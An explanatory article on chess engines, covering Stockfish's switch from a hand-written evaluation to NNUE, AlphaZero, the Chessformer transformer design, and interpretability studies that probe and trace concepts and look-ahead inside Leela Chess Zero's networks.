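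The other main consideration was speed. An ordinary move changes only two of a king's inputs, or three if it captures something, so the engine can update the first layer's previous result by adding and subtracting a few columns of weights instead of summing as many as 30 from scratch. This shortcut fails when a king moves, because all of that king's inputs change. The network has no input for castling rights or en passant captures. It can work without them because the search plays out the actual moves and uses the network only to evaluate the positions where it stops.

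In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reported a gain of 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo points over the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 fast games on one processor thread. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads, the gain was 89.5. Both versions used the same search, so these tests isolate the effect of the evaluation better than most comparisons between engines. The engine gained strength even though the network roughly halves the number of positions it can examine per second. The tests do not show how much of the gain came from the king-based inputs.

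Stockfish initially kept the old formula alongside the network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a hybrid that used the network in roughly balanced positions and the formula elsewhere gained about another 20 points. By 2023 the formula added little to the engine's strength. It was deleted in July of that year, and the accompanying message, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, said it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. Three tests of 100,000 games each found that removing it weakened the engine by between 1.7 and 2.4 points. The developers had kept it partly because they hoped it would lead to further inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but after five releases it had not. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, estimates that the formula on its own was by then about 250 points weaker than the network.

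Some of the formula's knowledge probably survived in the training data. Goucher explains that the network learned from positions that the classical version of Stockfish had scored after a deep search. Later networks could learn from searches that used earlier networks, which would gradually dilute what the first network had learned from the formula. The human assumptions in the first network's data were therefore less binding than those in the formula, and harder to find.

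### What Stockfish's users lost

In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), the user amchess objected to the deletion. He said comparing the weaker formula with the network revealed interesting patterns, and that many grandmasters he knew found this useful. This is one person's report, but Pálsson's thesis applies the same idea systematically.

Pálsson fitted a weighted sum of the old formula's named terms to the network's scores. The sum accounted for about half of the variation in those scores, so they are consistent with a good deal of traditional chess knowledge, but the named terms don't explain the other half. Among the important terms, king safety differed most between the formula and the network. By a measure that divides the prediction among the terms, it contributed 0.086 to the formula's score and only 0.019 to the network's. In two positions he examined,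 the formula scored the attacking side higher, mainly because of king safety, while the network correctly scored the defender slightly higher. The network also detected a knight fork without search, whereas the formula would have needed to look ahead.

The total score also changed meaning in release 15.1, when Stockfish stopped tying +1 to the value of one pawn and defined it as a 50% chance of winning. This is arguably easier to check than a value in pawns, because one can count how often such positions are won, but the score no longer comes with a list of reasons.

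### What AlphaZero was given

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which first played chess in 2017, had no hand-written evaluation. It began with random weights and learned entirely by self-play. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it beat Stockfish 8 by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. The match is weaker evidence about built-in knowledge than the NNUE tests, because the two programs also used different search methods and hardware. Metcalf judged in 2022 that Stockfish with NNUE had probably overtaken AlphaZero.

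AlphaZero also started with some knowledge from its designers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes what they supplied. The program had the rules, which it needed to play legal games and score them. Its input was a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8, most of which marked where one type of piece stood in the current position or one of the seven before it. Other grids gave the side to move, castling rights and move counts. As in NNUE, the board was turned round for Black.

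The network had 20 main layers built from 3×3 convolutions, which kept the assumptions of locality and translation equivariance. Its policy covered 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, such as a knight's jump or a slide of a given length. A tree search ran 800 simulations before each training move. The search chose somewhat better moves than the network did alone, so training the network to predict both those choices and the results of the games improved it, and the better network improved the next round of searches.

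The designers dropped hand-written chess knowledge, including piece values, king safety and openings. They kept the geometry of the board, the symmetry between the players and a procedure for looking ahead. These assumptions help a network learn chess, but they provide no concepts for explaining why it evaluates a particular position as it does.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took much of the missing vocabulary from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. They used its terms as concepts to look for in AlphaZero's network, and added 116 more specific ones, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. Each concept was a function c that assigned a number to any position. For a numerical concept, they trained a linear probe on the activations z of one layer by minimising

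(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|).

The last term penalises large weights, so the probe could draw on only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. This made the probe less likely to learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 others. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training to map when and where each concept appeared in the network.

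The rules of chess and the pieces on the board determine every one of these concepts, so the input always contains the information. The probe can only test how easily a simple model can extract it, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw input, and others to predict random numbers instead of concepts. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the input, which suggests that the network had partly computed them.

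Stockfish 8's total score was almost impossible to predict early in training, but from 64,000 steps onwards a probe on the tenth layer scored above 0.75. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value output from piece counts, and the weights converged on roughly the piece values that beginners learn. When they used broader concepts as inputs, material became important first, and king safety and mobility later.

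Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between successive versions before he saw these measurements. He thought the program improved mainly at judging material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and mainly at king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. His order matches the order found from the value output, which is some evidence that the measurements reflect how the program played.

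McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation did not need to account for this, because its search always played out such exchanges. AlphaZero's search could stop halfway through one, so representing the next moves would help its network. Another probe could detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate, and its accuracy rose throughout the network. The researchers infer that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. Later work on Leela Chess Zero, AlphaZero's open-source successor, takes this finding much further.

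Some of the networks' preferences came from chance in training rather than from chess itself. After the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, two of four training runs gave 86–89% of their probability to one standard reply, 3...a6, and the other two gave 89–93% to another, 3...Nf6. The runs differed only in their random seed, and opening theory regards the replies as about equally good.

### How far to trust the probes

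A probe may find information that the network does not use, or it may find something that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems and explain why it is difficult to address them by changing one concept at a time. If a queen is pinned against its king, one cannot make the queen safe from capture without changing other concepts as well. Editing the activations directly may push the network into states that never occur in play.

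A low score is also ambiguous. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen using activations specific to the queen's square. A probe that can use only a few activations may detect the queen on the squares where queens are most often lost and miss it elsewhere. Concepts about pawns scored particularly low, perhaps for this reason. Scores for other concepts, such as threats and material imbalance, peaked in an early layer and then fell. The network may have finished using that information, or recoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

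The architecture also affects the maps. Scores for threats rise gradually partly because convolutions need several layers to carry a bishop's attack across the board. A network with a different design could learn the same concept and show it in a different place.

Pálsson tested how well probe accuracy tracks a concept's importance. He trained versions of Stockfish's network on data from which he had removed one concept, such as having an extra queen, and had them play the normal version. The loss of Elo measured how much the concept mattered. Across six concepts, this loss had a correlation of 0.69 with the accuracy of a linear probe, and 0.92 with a measure comparing a more flexible probe's accuracy on the normal and retrained networks. Six concepts are too few to rank the methods firmly, but the result suggests that removing a concept and retraining is more informative than a single probe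 score. It also takes far more computation, and for AlphaZero it would mean repeating an enormous training run for each concept.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts can only find concepts that humans have already named. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for new ones instead. They compared the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior alternatives, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it improved the move choices of a weaker version of the network, and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

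Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They solved puzzles based on the concepts without help, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. The concepts had no names or definitions, so the players had to work them out from examples.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the concepts caused the improvement. Other grandmasters might have gained as much from practising without AlphaZero's lines, or from seeing its lines for positions unrelated to any concept. Answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's preferred move, so players could also have improved by getting used to its general style. With only four participants, a somewhat easier final set of puzzles could also have raised the scores. The experiment makes it plausible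 that strong players can learn from the network's internal concepts, but it did not test whether they could explain its moves better afterwards.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known account of such episodes in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later stalls. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, especially search and learning, outperform the hand-built ones. His main examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

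Stockfish's history supports him in an important respect. Its developers kept one of the best hand-written evaluations alongside a network for three years and found that the hand-written evaluation added almost nothing. The network won on the same hardware while examining about half as many positions, so more computing during play does not explain the result. The extra computing went into training, especially the searches that produced the training data. Goucher says these searches took far more computing than training the network on the data.

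Critics argue that the winning systems still contained a great deal of human design. Gary Marcus said this about AlphaZero in 2018, before Sutton's essay appeared, citing its built-in tree search among other things. Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that convolution is itself a human idea about images. Sutton's chess example, the IBM machine Deep Blue that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched on an enormous scale but also used hand-written terms to evaluate positions. Sutton does allow for convolution, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much to build in and of what kind. Some game-specific additions helped KataGo, a Go program that trained with far less computing than AlphaZero's successors in that game.

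How explainable a model is depends more on which assumptions are built into it than on how many. Stockfish and AlphaZero kept assumptions about geometry, symmetry and search because these made learning or play more efficient. They dropped those expressed as named chess concepts, such as king safety and passed pawns, and researchers have had to use probes to look for these concepts in the trained networks. Leela Chess Zero's developers later also replaced convolution with a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token.

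## Chessformer: a chess network built around the board

Leela's convolutional networks tended to miss ideas that involve distant squares, such as several pieces lined up on a file. Its developers began replacing them with transformers in 2022, and Daniel Monroe's post for Leela Chess Zero, *Transformer Progress* (2024), describes how they adapted the standard design to chess. Monroe later developed a general version with researchers in Toronto. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) apply it both to playing as well as possible and to predicting human players' moves. They report better results on both tasks and argue that the same design choices make the network easier to study.

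### One token for each square

Chessformer divides a position into 64 tokens, one for each square. A token starts as a list of 12 numbers, one for each type and colour of piece, with a 1 for the piece on that square and zeros elsewhere. Adding the previous seven positions lengthens each list to 96 numbers. As with AlphaZero, the squares are arranged from the point of view of the player to move. The version for Leela adds castling rights, repetitions and a few other details, which made no noticeable difference in early tests.

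Earlier chess transformers used other kinds of token. Allie, which predicts human moves, has one token for each move played so far. It has to infer what stands on c5 from the list of moves, and Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that such models reconstruct the board at every token. Maia-2, which also predicts human moves, runs convolutional layers over the board and uses their output channels as tokens. A channel is the 8×8 grid of responses from one filter, so each token covers the whole board. An attention weight between two tokens therefore does not link two places on the board.

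The closest predecessor is the searchless chess player that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind and described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They encoded each position as a string of 77 characters, 64 for the squares and the rest for information such as castling rights and move counts. The squares are in reading order from a8 to h1, so h2 and a1 are next to each other in the string even though they are on opposite edges of the board. A rook can move between c1 and c5 in one move, but they are 32 places apart in the string.

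According to Monroe and colleagues, this network used a rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are in the input sequence. That would weaken the link between a8 and h1 more than the link between any other two squares, even though they are at opposite ends of a long diagonal. But Ruoss and colleagues describe a learned encoding, which gives each place in the sequence its own trainable vector and does not favour nearby characters. If they are right, their network could learn the geometry of the board, but the design gave it little help.

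### Adding geometry to attention

An attention layer contains several heads, which are separate attention computations with their own queries, keys and values. To the ordinary query–key scores, Chessformer adds a second score for each pair of squares, which its designers call Geometric Attention Bias (GAB). For head h and position x,

Attentionₕ = softmax(QₕKₕᵀ/√d + Bₕ(x))Vₕ, where Bₕ(x) = Σₖ mₕₖ(x)Tₖ.

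Each Tₖ is a template, a 64×64 table with one number for every ordered pair of squares. The network learns the templates during training, and all its layers share them. The mixing weights mₕₖ(x) determine how much of each template a head uses in the current position. In the two larger models of human play, each layer computes them in four steps:

1. Reduce each of the 64 tokens to 32 numbers and join the results into a list of 2,048.
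2. Compress the list into a summary of 128 numbers.
3. Use the summary to compute 128 mixing weights for each head, one per template.
4. Add up the weighted templates to get a 64×64 table for each head, and add this table to the head's ordinary attention scores.

Because the summary covers the whole board, the geometry can change with the type of position. In a closed position, for example, locked pawns block the lines between distant squares, so links between those squares should usually count for less.

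Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a white rook on c1. The ordinary scores are high for important pieces, and the GAB scores are high for squares a rook's move away. A pinned black knight on c5 satisfies both conditions, so it gets the most attention. The numbers and the other three squares below are invented to show the arithmetic, as if only four squares mattered:

| Square | Ordinary score | GAB score | Sum | Attention without GAB | Attention with GAB |
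|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c5, black knight | 2 | 2 | 4 | 44% | 84% |
| g8, black king | 2 | −1 | 1 | 44% | 4% |
| c3, empty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6% | 11% |
| h6, empty | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6% | 1% |

The token for c1 now draws most of its new information from c5. After the last layer, the network turns each token into a query for moves that start on its square and a key for moves that end there. The score for a move from square i to square j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, so the score for the rook capturing the knight is the entry for c1 and c5 in another 64×64 table. A softmax turns these scores into the policy. Promotions need an extra score for each choice of piece, and castling counts as a king move of two squares. The value output averages all 64 tokens and predicts a win, draw or loss.

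Chessformer's design assumes that squares are fixed places, that any two of them may have their own relation, and that this relation may depend on the rest of the position. The designers did not encode the rook's move. GAB is a soft preference, because a high ordinary score can outweigh a low GAB score. It also assumes less than a simpler alternative, the relative bias, which uses one number for all pairs of squares with the same displacement. A relative bias needs only 15 × 15 = 225 numbers per head, but it has to treat the pair c1 and c5 like the pair c2 and c6. GAB drops this form of translation equivariance.

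The move output is more restrictive because a move's score depends directly on only two tokens, although both already contain information from across the board. Move scores are easier to explain because they correspond to named squares, as the attention weights do.

### Testing the encoding by itself

To isolate the effect of GAB, Monroe and colleagues trained four small networks on games that Leela had played against itself. All four represented the board's squares as tokens and had the same kind of move output. One used an absolute encoding (a learned vector added to each token to mark its square), one used a relative bias, and two used GAB. Each pair of networks then played 200 games without search.

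| Encoding | Parameters | Operations per position | Policy accuracy | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 million | 210 million | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 ± 18 |
| Relative bias | 3.67 million | 210 million | 57.5% | 63.2% | 40 ± 18 |
| GAB, smaller | 2.51 million | 131 million | 57.0% | 61.5% | −4 ± 18 |
| GAB | 4.01 million | 228 million | 58.5% | 64.2% | 83 ± 18 |

A lead of 83 Elo points means an expected score of about 62%. The larger GAB network has 9% more parameters than the absolute baseline, so size may account for a little of its lead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024), an earlier study of a related design, found that doubling a network of about 6 million parameters raised policy accuracy by around 1.5 percentage points. At that rate, 9% more parameters would add about 0.2 of the 1.9 percentage points that GAB gained. The smaller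 GAB network avoids this problem because it roughly matches the absolute baseline with 68% of the parameters and 62% of the computation. The Elo error margins cover chance in the games but not differences between training runs.

The relative bias in this experiment is fixed and also shares numbers between pairs of squares, so the experiment does not show that the geometry has to change with the position. Leela's developers had tried the design in between, a fixed 64×64 table for each head. Leela Chess Zero says that this table made a network play as if it were 50% larger, and that generating the table from the position, a method the developers called "smolgen", added another 50% but reduced speed by 10%. The post does not give the measurements behind these estimates. If the estimates are right, much of the benefit comes from giving every pair of squares its own number.

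Monroe also had good results with a different fixed encoding that Peter Shaw and colleagues devised for language. It adds learned vectors for each pair of tokens to the queries, keys and values. In a network of about 6 million parameters, policy accuracy rose from 57.4% with an absolute encoding to 59.3% with Shaw's, nearly the same gain as GAB's. The two experiments used different network sizes and training runs, so we can't use them to rank the encodings. However, Monroe calls the encoding in the network that generated his training games "slightly weaker", and the later paper says that what appears to be the same network used GAB. A fixed encoding may therefore do as well as GAB or better.

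GAB also works with standard fast attention software, and its geometric scores form a separate term that a researcher can inspect. Shaw's method combines geometry and content in a single product, which makes them harder to tell apart. If Shaw's encoding is slightly stronger, choosing GAB would give up a little accuracy for a form that is easier to interpret.

### How much the complete engine gained

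To test full-strength play, Monroe and colleagues compared Leela-CF, a Chessformer with 191 million parameters, with Leela-CNN, a convolutional network with 195 million parameters that Leela had previously used in tournaments. Both ran inside Leela's search. They played 2,000 games at each of three speeds, on the same hardware and with equal time. Each side had roughly 8 seconds per game at the fastest speed and 32 at the slowest, plus a small increment per move.

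Leela-CF gained 112 Elo points in the fastest games, 111 in longer ones and 105 in the longest, each with a margin of error of at most 7. It won 846 of the fastest games, lost 223 and drew 931. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in similar tests between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of work. The games began from unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws and can widen a rating gap compared with ordinary openings.

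These matches compare two complete networks, so they do not measure the effect of GAB or even of the architecture alone. In size and computing cost, Leela-CNN matches a network called T78 from December 2021, and Leela-CF matches BT4 from February 2024. Leela Chess Zero gives ratings for the networks in between, all playing from the policy without search:

| Network | Date | Parameters | Lead over T78 | Main changes |
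|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | 13 | Transformer without GAB |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | 123 | GAB, more heads and layers |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 million | 179 | More heads, richer input layer |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 million | 270 | Larger network |

The first transformer was hardly stronger than T78, but it had fewer than half the parameters and used less than half the computation. The next 110 points came with BT2, which added GAB, and the remaining 147 came later. If the gains add up, GAB accounts for at most about 110 of the 270 points, and probably less, because BT2 also had more heads and layers.

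The training data is another possible cause of Leela-CF's advantage. Leela-CF learned from games played by a transformer that examined 600 positions before each move, and it became stronger than that transformer. Monroe and colleagues report that, in early experiments, Chessformers reached almost the same strength whether the training games came from convolutional networks or from other Chessformers. They infer that the strength of the network generating the games matters more than its architecture. But they matched Leela-CF against an existing convolutional network instead of training a new one on the newer games, so the matches cannot show how much of the advantage comes from better data and how much from better design.

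### Playing without search

A network can play without search either by choosing the move with the highest probability in its policy, which takes one evaluation, or by evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the best move, which takes about 20. Monroe and colleagues tested both methods against the networks of Ruoss and colleagues, which also evaluate every legal move.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
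|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF, value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela-CNN, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela-CNN, value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

Leela-CF's policy is 75 points ahead of the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues and uses 1/56 of the computation. It is 278 points ahead of Leela-CNN's policy. The gap between Leela-CF and Leela-CNN is much smaller when both use search, which suggests that search makes up for many of the weaker network's mistakes.

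The comparison with Ruoss and colleagues provides little evidence about which tokens or position encoding work best. They used a plain transformer to see how closely it could imitate Stockfish. They trained it on 10 million human games, with Stockfish spending 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. Leela-CF was trained on Leela's own games, with the outcomes and the search's choices as targets, and its input included earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues warn that such differences make direct comparisons between engines unreliable. Monroe and colleagues did not run a controlled test comparing square tokens with character or move tokens, so the evidence for square tokens is weaker than the evidence for GAB.

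The ratings also depend on the opponents. The 2299 comes from a tournament between engines, whereas the same network reached 2895 in fast online games against humans. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) therefore avoid calling such networks grandmasters in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They trained Leela's released Chessformer further through self-play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of their puzzles, up from 93.9%, and played at least as well as before. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points, so the puzzle column is a poor guide to playing strength. Training can also change a fixed architecture's strength by more than three times the 83 points that separated GAB from the absolute encoding in the small networks.

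### Tournament results against Stockfish

Leela used networks of this family to win three Top Chess Engine Championship events ahead of Stockfish: Cup 11 in January 2023, Swiss 6 in early 2024 and Swiss 7 in September 2024. It beat Stockfish in the cup final with two wins, one loss and 13 draws. The organiser's report, Chessdom's *TCEC Season 24 kicks off with Lc0 winning the Cup*, notes that a lower-rated engine sometimes wins such short matches.

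The outcome of a Swiss event depends more on results against weaker engines. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* gives Leela 15.5 points out of 22 and Stockfish 14.5. The two were level in their games against each other, and Leela came first because Stockfish dropped more points against other engines.

Stockfish has won the championship's main title in every season since 2020. In the 100-game final of 2025, it scored 57.5 points against Leela, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. The cup final of November 2026 was closer, with five wins for Stockfish, four for Leela and 15 draws. The new architecture has made Leela a serious rival, but it has not overtaken Stockfish, which still uses the small, fast kind of network it adopted in 2020.

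### Predicting human moves

Monroe and colleagues also used the design for Maia-3, which predicts the move a human player of a given rating will make. They trained it on fast games from the website Lichess, played between January 2023 and July 2025, and resampled the games so that all skill levels were equally common. The network receives both players' ratings along with the position. The test set contains 884,049 positions from games played in 2022. It excludes the first ten moves of each game and any position in which a player was short of time.

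| Model | Parameters | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |

The largest Maia-3 beats a model more than four times its size, and the small one comes within 0.5 points of that same model with about one seventieth of its parameters. GAB explains only part of this. At the small size, an absolute encoding scored 54.7%, a relative bias 54.6% and GAB 55.4%, with margins of error of 0.1 points. A GAB network with 3 million parameters scored 54.8%, about the same as the two baselines, which had 4.6 million. The relative bias added 40 Elo points in the strength test but did not help here.

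The seven earlier positions had a larger effect than GAB. Without them, the small model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.0%, twice the loss from replacing GAB with an absolute encoding. They probably explain part of the lead over Maia-2, which takes only the current position as input, but they cannot explain the lead over Allie, which takes the whole game. Even with an absolute encoding, the small network was only one point behind Allie without search, so most of the reduction in parameters must come from something other than GAB. The square tokens, the move output and the training games could all contribute, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

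Earlier positions contain little information about which move is best, but they can reveal a player's plans and habits. Including them helped most in predicting weaker players' moves, while a larger network and a better encoding helped most with strong players. For very strong players, Maia-3 beat the best earlier searchless model by up to 5 points. For weaker players, its accuracy levelled off at around 50%, probably because they play inconsistently. A better model can improve accuracy less when the outcome is partly random, as with noisy medical and credit data.

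A model like this could show a chess teacher which mistakes are typical at a given rating. But predicting a mistake does not explain it, and the accuracy figures do not measure how well anyone understands the model.

### How far the design depends on chess

Chess suits GAB unusually well. The board always has the same 64 squares, so a template needs only 4,096 numbers, and Leela-CF's 256 templates take up about a million of its 191 million parameters. Template size grows quadratically with the number of tokens, so for the 361 points of a Go board, each template would need 130,321 numbers, and 256 templates would take up about 33 million parameters.

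The tokens also have to keep their identities from one input to the next. The relation between c1 and c5 is useful in every game because a rook can always move between them when the way is clear. The third and seventh words of a sentence have no such fixed relation, since they may be a verb and its object in one sentence and barely related in the next. A language network could still compute a table from its input, but templates tied to word positions could learn much less.

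To use GAB, a designer must know what the fixed places are and how to describe an action in terms of them, but need not know how the pieces move, because the model learns the templates during training. A chessboard provides the places and a way to describe actions, but in many other problems finding them would take most of the effort. Monroe and colleagues tested the design only on chess and acknowledge that its benefits may depend on geometric relations being central to the domain.

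## What researchers can read inside chess transformers

Monroe and colleagues argue that Chessformer is easier to study than earlier chess models because each of its tokens stands for a square and its attention weights link those squares. This is a clear advantage over Allie and Maia-2, whose tokens do not stand for single squares. The advantage over AlphaZero is smaller, because AlphaZero is a convolutional network and each of its channels is also a map of the board. Unlike a convolution, though, attention gives each pair of distant squares its own weight, which researchers can read or set to zero. Some of the best evidence about Leela comes from such weights.

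### Attention scores and features on squares

Monroe and colleagues compared rows of GAB's geometric scores with rows of the ordinary query–key scores in Maia-3 across 30,000 positions. A row contains one square's scores for all 64 squares.

| Average correlation between rows for | GAB | Ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|
| The same square in different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares in the same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

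GAB scores depend mostly on which square is attending, while ordinary scores depend mostly on the board position. Someone who has learned a head's geometry in a few positions can therefore expect it to hold roughly in others. The geometry can still change during a game, as with one head in Leela-CF that covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mainly king moves late in the game. The correlations don't measure how much either score affects the choice of move.

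Monroe and colleagues then trained a transcoder on two of the eight layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. They picked these layers partly because preliminary checks found the most interpretable features there. Of the transcoder's 8,192 features, they described the first 20 from each layer, a fair sample of those two layers but not of the whole network. One feature marks squares from which a knight could give check, and another marks an enemy bishop or knight pinned against a rook at the edge of the board. Some features made sense only once the researchers saw which square had activated them. At least six of the 40 had no clear meaning, and two responded to either of two unrelated things, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn.

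The researchers labelled these features themselves and did not repeat the analysis on any other architecture. Their claim that Chessformer is easier to interpret therefore rests on its design and on examples, not on a measured comparison.

### Look-ahead without search

Square tokens had already proved useful two years earlier. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's policy network works out future moves internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. They studied a 109-million-parameter transformer with search switched off.

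In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already represent the rook move while it is choosing the knight move. Since the policy scores a move from its start and end squares, the researchers guessed that the network stores future moves on the squares they involve, which in this puzzle meant h4.

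The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version could not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly changed the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

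Doing this in layer 10 on the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example, counting Black's reply as the second) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it on the most influential other square, excluding the first move's end square and the square the researchers had changed, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. The changed square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's end square in the middle layers, and the first move's end square in the late ones.

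One attention head, L12H12, accounts for part of that shift by carrying information from the third move's end square to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set the head's attention weight between these squares to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, and it had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. They also inspected the network's 360 heads and found 78 whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. These heads may help the network compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

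The patching and the deleted weight, unlike the probe, show that the network uses this information. The result applies to a narrow set of positions because the filtering favoured sacrifices. After filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of puzzles, up from 47%. The effects are weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this varies greatly with the position.

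### Following one move through the network

Jenner and colleagues were looking for something specific. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to map everything that contributes to a move in BT4, a later and larger Leela network. They trained a transcoder for each MLP and a similar substitute, called Lorsa, for each attention layer. A Lorsa feature gathers one kind of information from other squares, such as where a bishop can move.

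Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and ordinary MLP neurons from 1 to 5 without knowing which they were judging. The consistency score measured how much the positions that activated a feature had in common.

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

Unusually, people other than the researchers judged how readable this chess network is. The low score for neurons suggests that single neurons in this network are hard to read. There were only three raters, however, and they judged whether a feature had a consistent pattern, not whether it helped them understand a move.

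Lin and colleagues also checked selected features against written rules. A feature for enemy knights was active on those knights and nowhere else. Another feature seemed to mark mating threats by the enemy queen, but only 67% of its activations fitted that rule, and it was active for only 10% of such threats. A short label can therefore describe a feature poorly even when the feature looks consistent.

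To find the pathway behind a move, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take each feature that is active in the position, subtract its contribution from the residual stream, and record how much the move's probability changes.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects.
3. For each pair of these in different layers, subtract the earlier feature and record how much the later one changes.
4. Link the pairs that affect each other and drop the weakest links.

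The subtraction takes place inside the original network, so the measured effects are on Leela itself, not on a substitute. But a pathway can contain only what the substitutes have captured. They account for more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output, so they could miss almost 40% of it in the worst layers.

The main example is a position where White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 solves 99.6% of such puzzles, but here it assigns the mate a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it assigns to capturing a knight with a pawn. The mate works because a bishop on d3 supports the queen and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook that would otherwise defend h7. Both facts appear in the pathway. Cutting the attention that carries the bishop's influence from d3 to h7 lowered the mate's probability to 23.4%. Copying the feature for "defended by the enemy rook" from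 g7 to h7 lowered the probability to 9.3%.

The pathway also contained a feature for White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing that feature raised the mate's probability to 90.6%, almost exactly as much as taking the pawn off the board did. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. Their follow-up tests of this explanation changed probabilities by only two to four percentage points, so the evidence that the pawn caused the mistake is much stronger than the evidence for why it did.

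Across 1,000 random positions, the features that affected a move were increasingly concentrated on its start and end squares in later layers, and by the last layer they were almost entirely there. Lin and colleagues connect this to the policy's design. The policy computes a move's raw score from those two squares' tokens alone, so part of the pattern is unavoidable. The gradual buildup through the earlier layers is more informative, because the design does not require it. A natural comparison would be a network with a different kind of move output, but they studied only BT4.

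They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network rated one move much higher than the other. An explanation of why Leela ranked one move first therefore contains little about why it ranked the next best move lower.

### The same network at different skill levels

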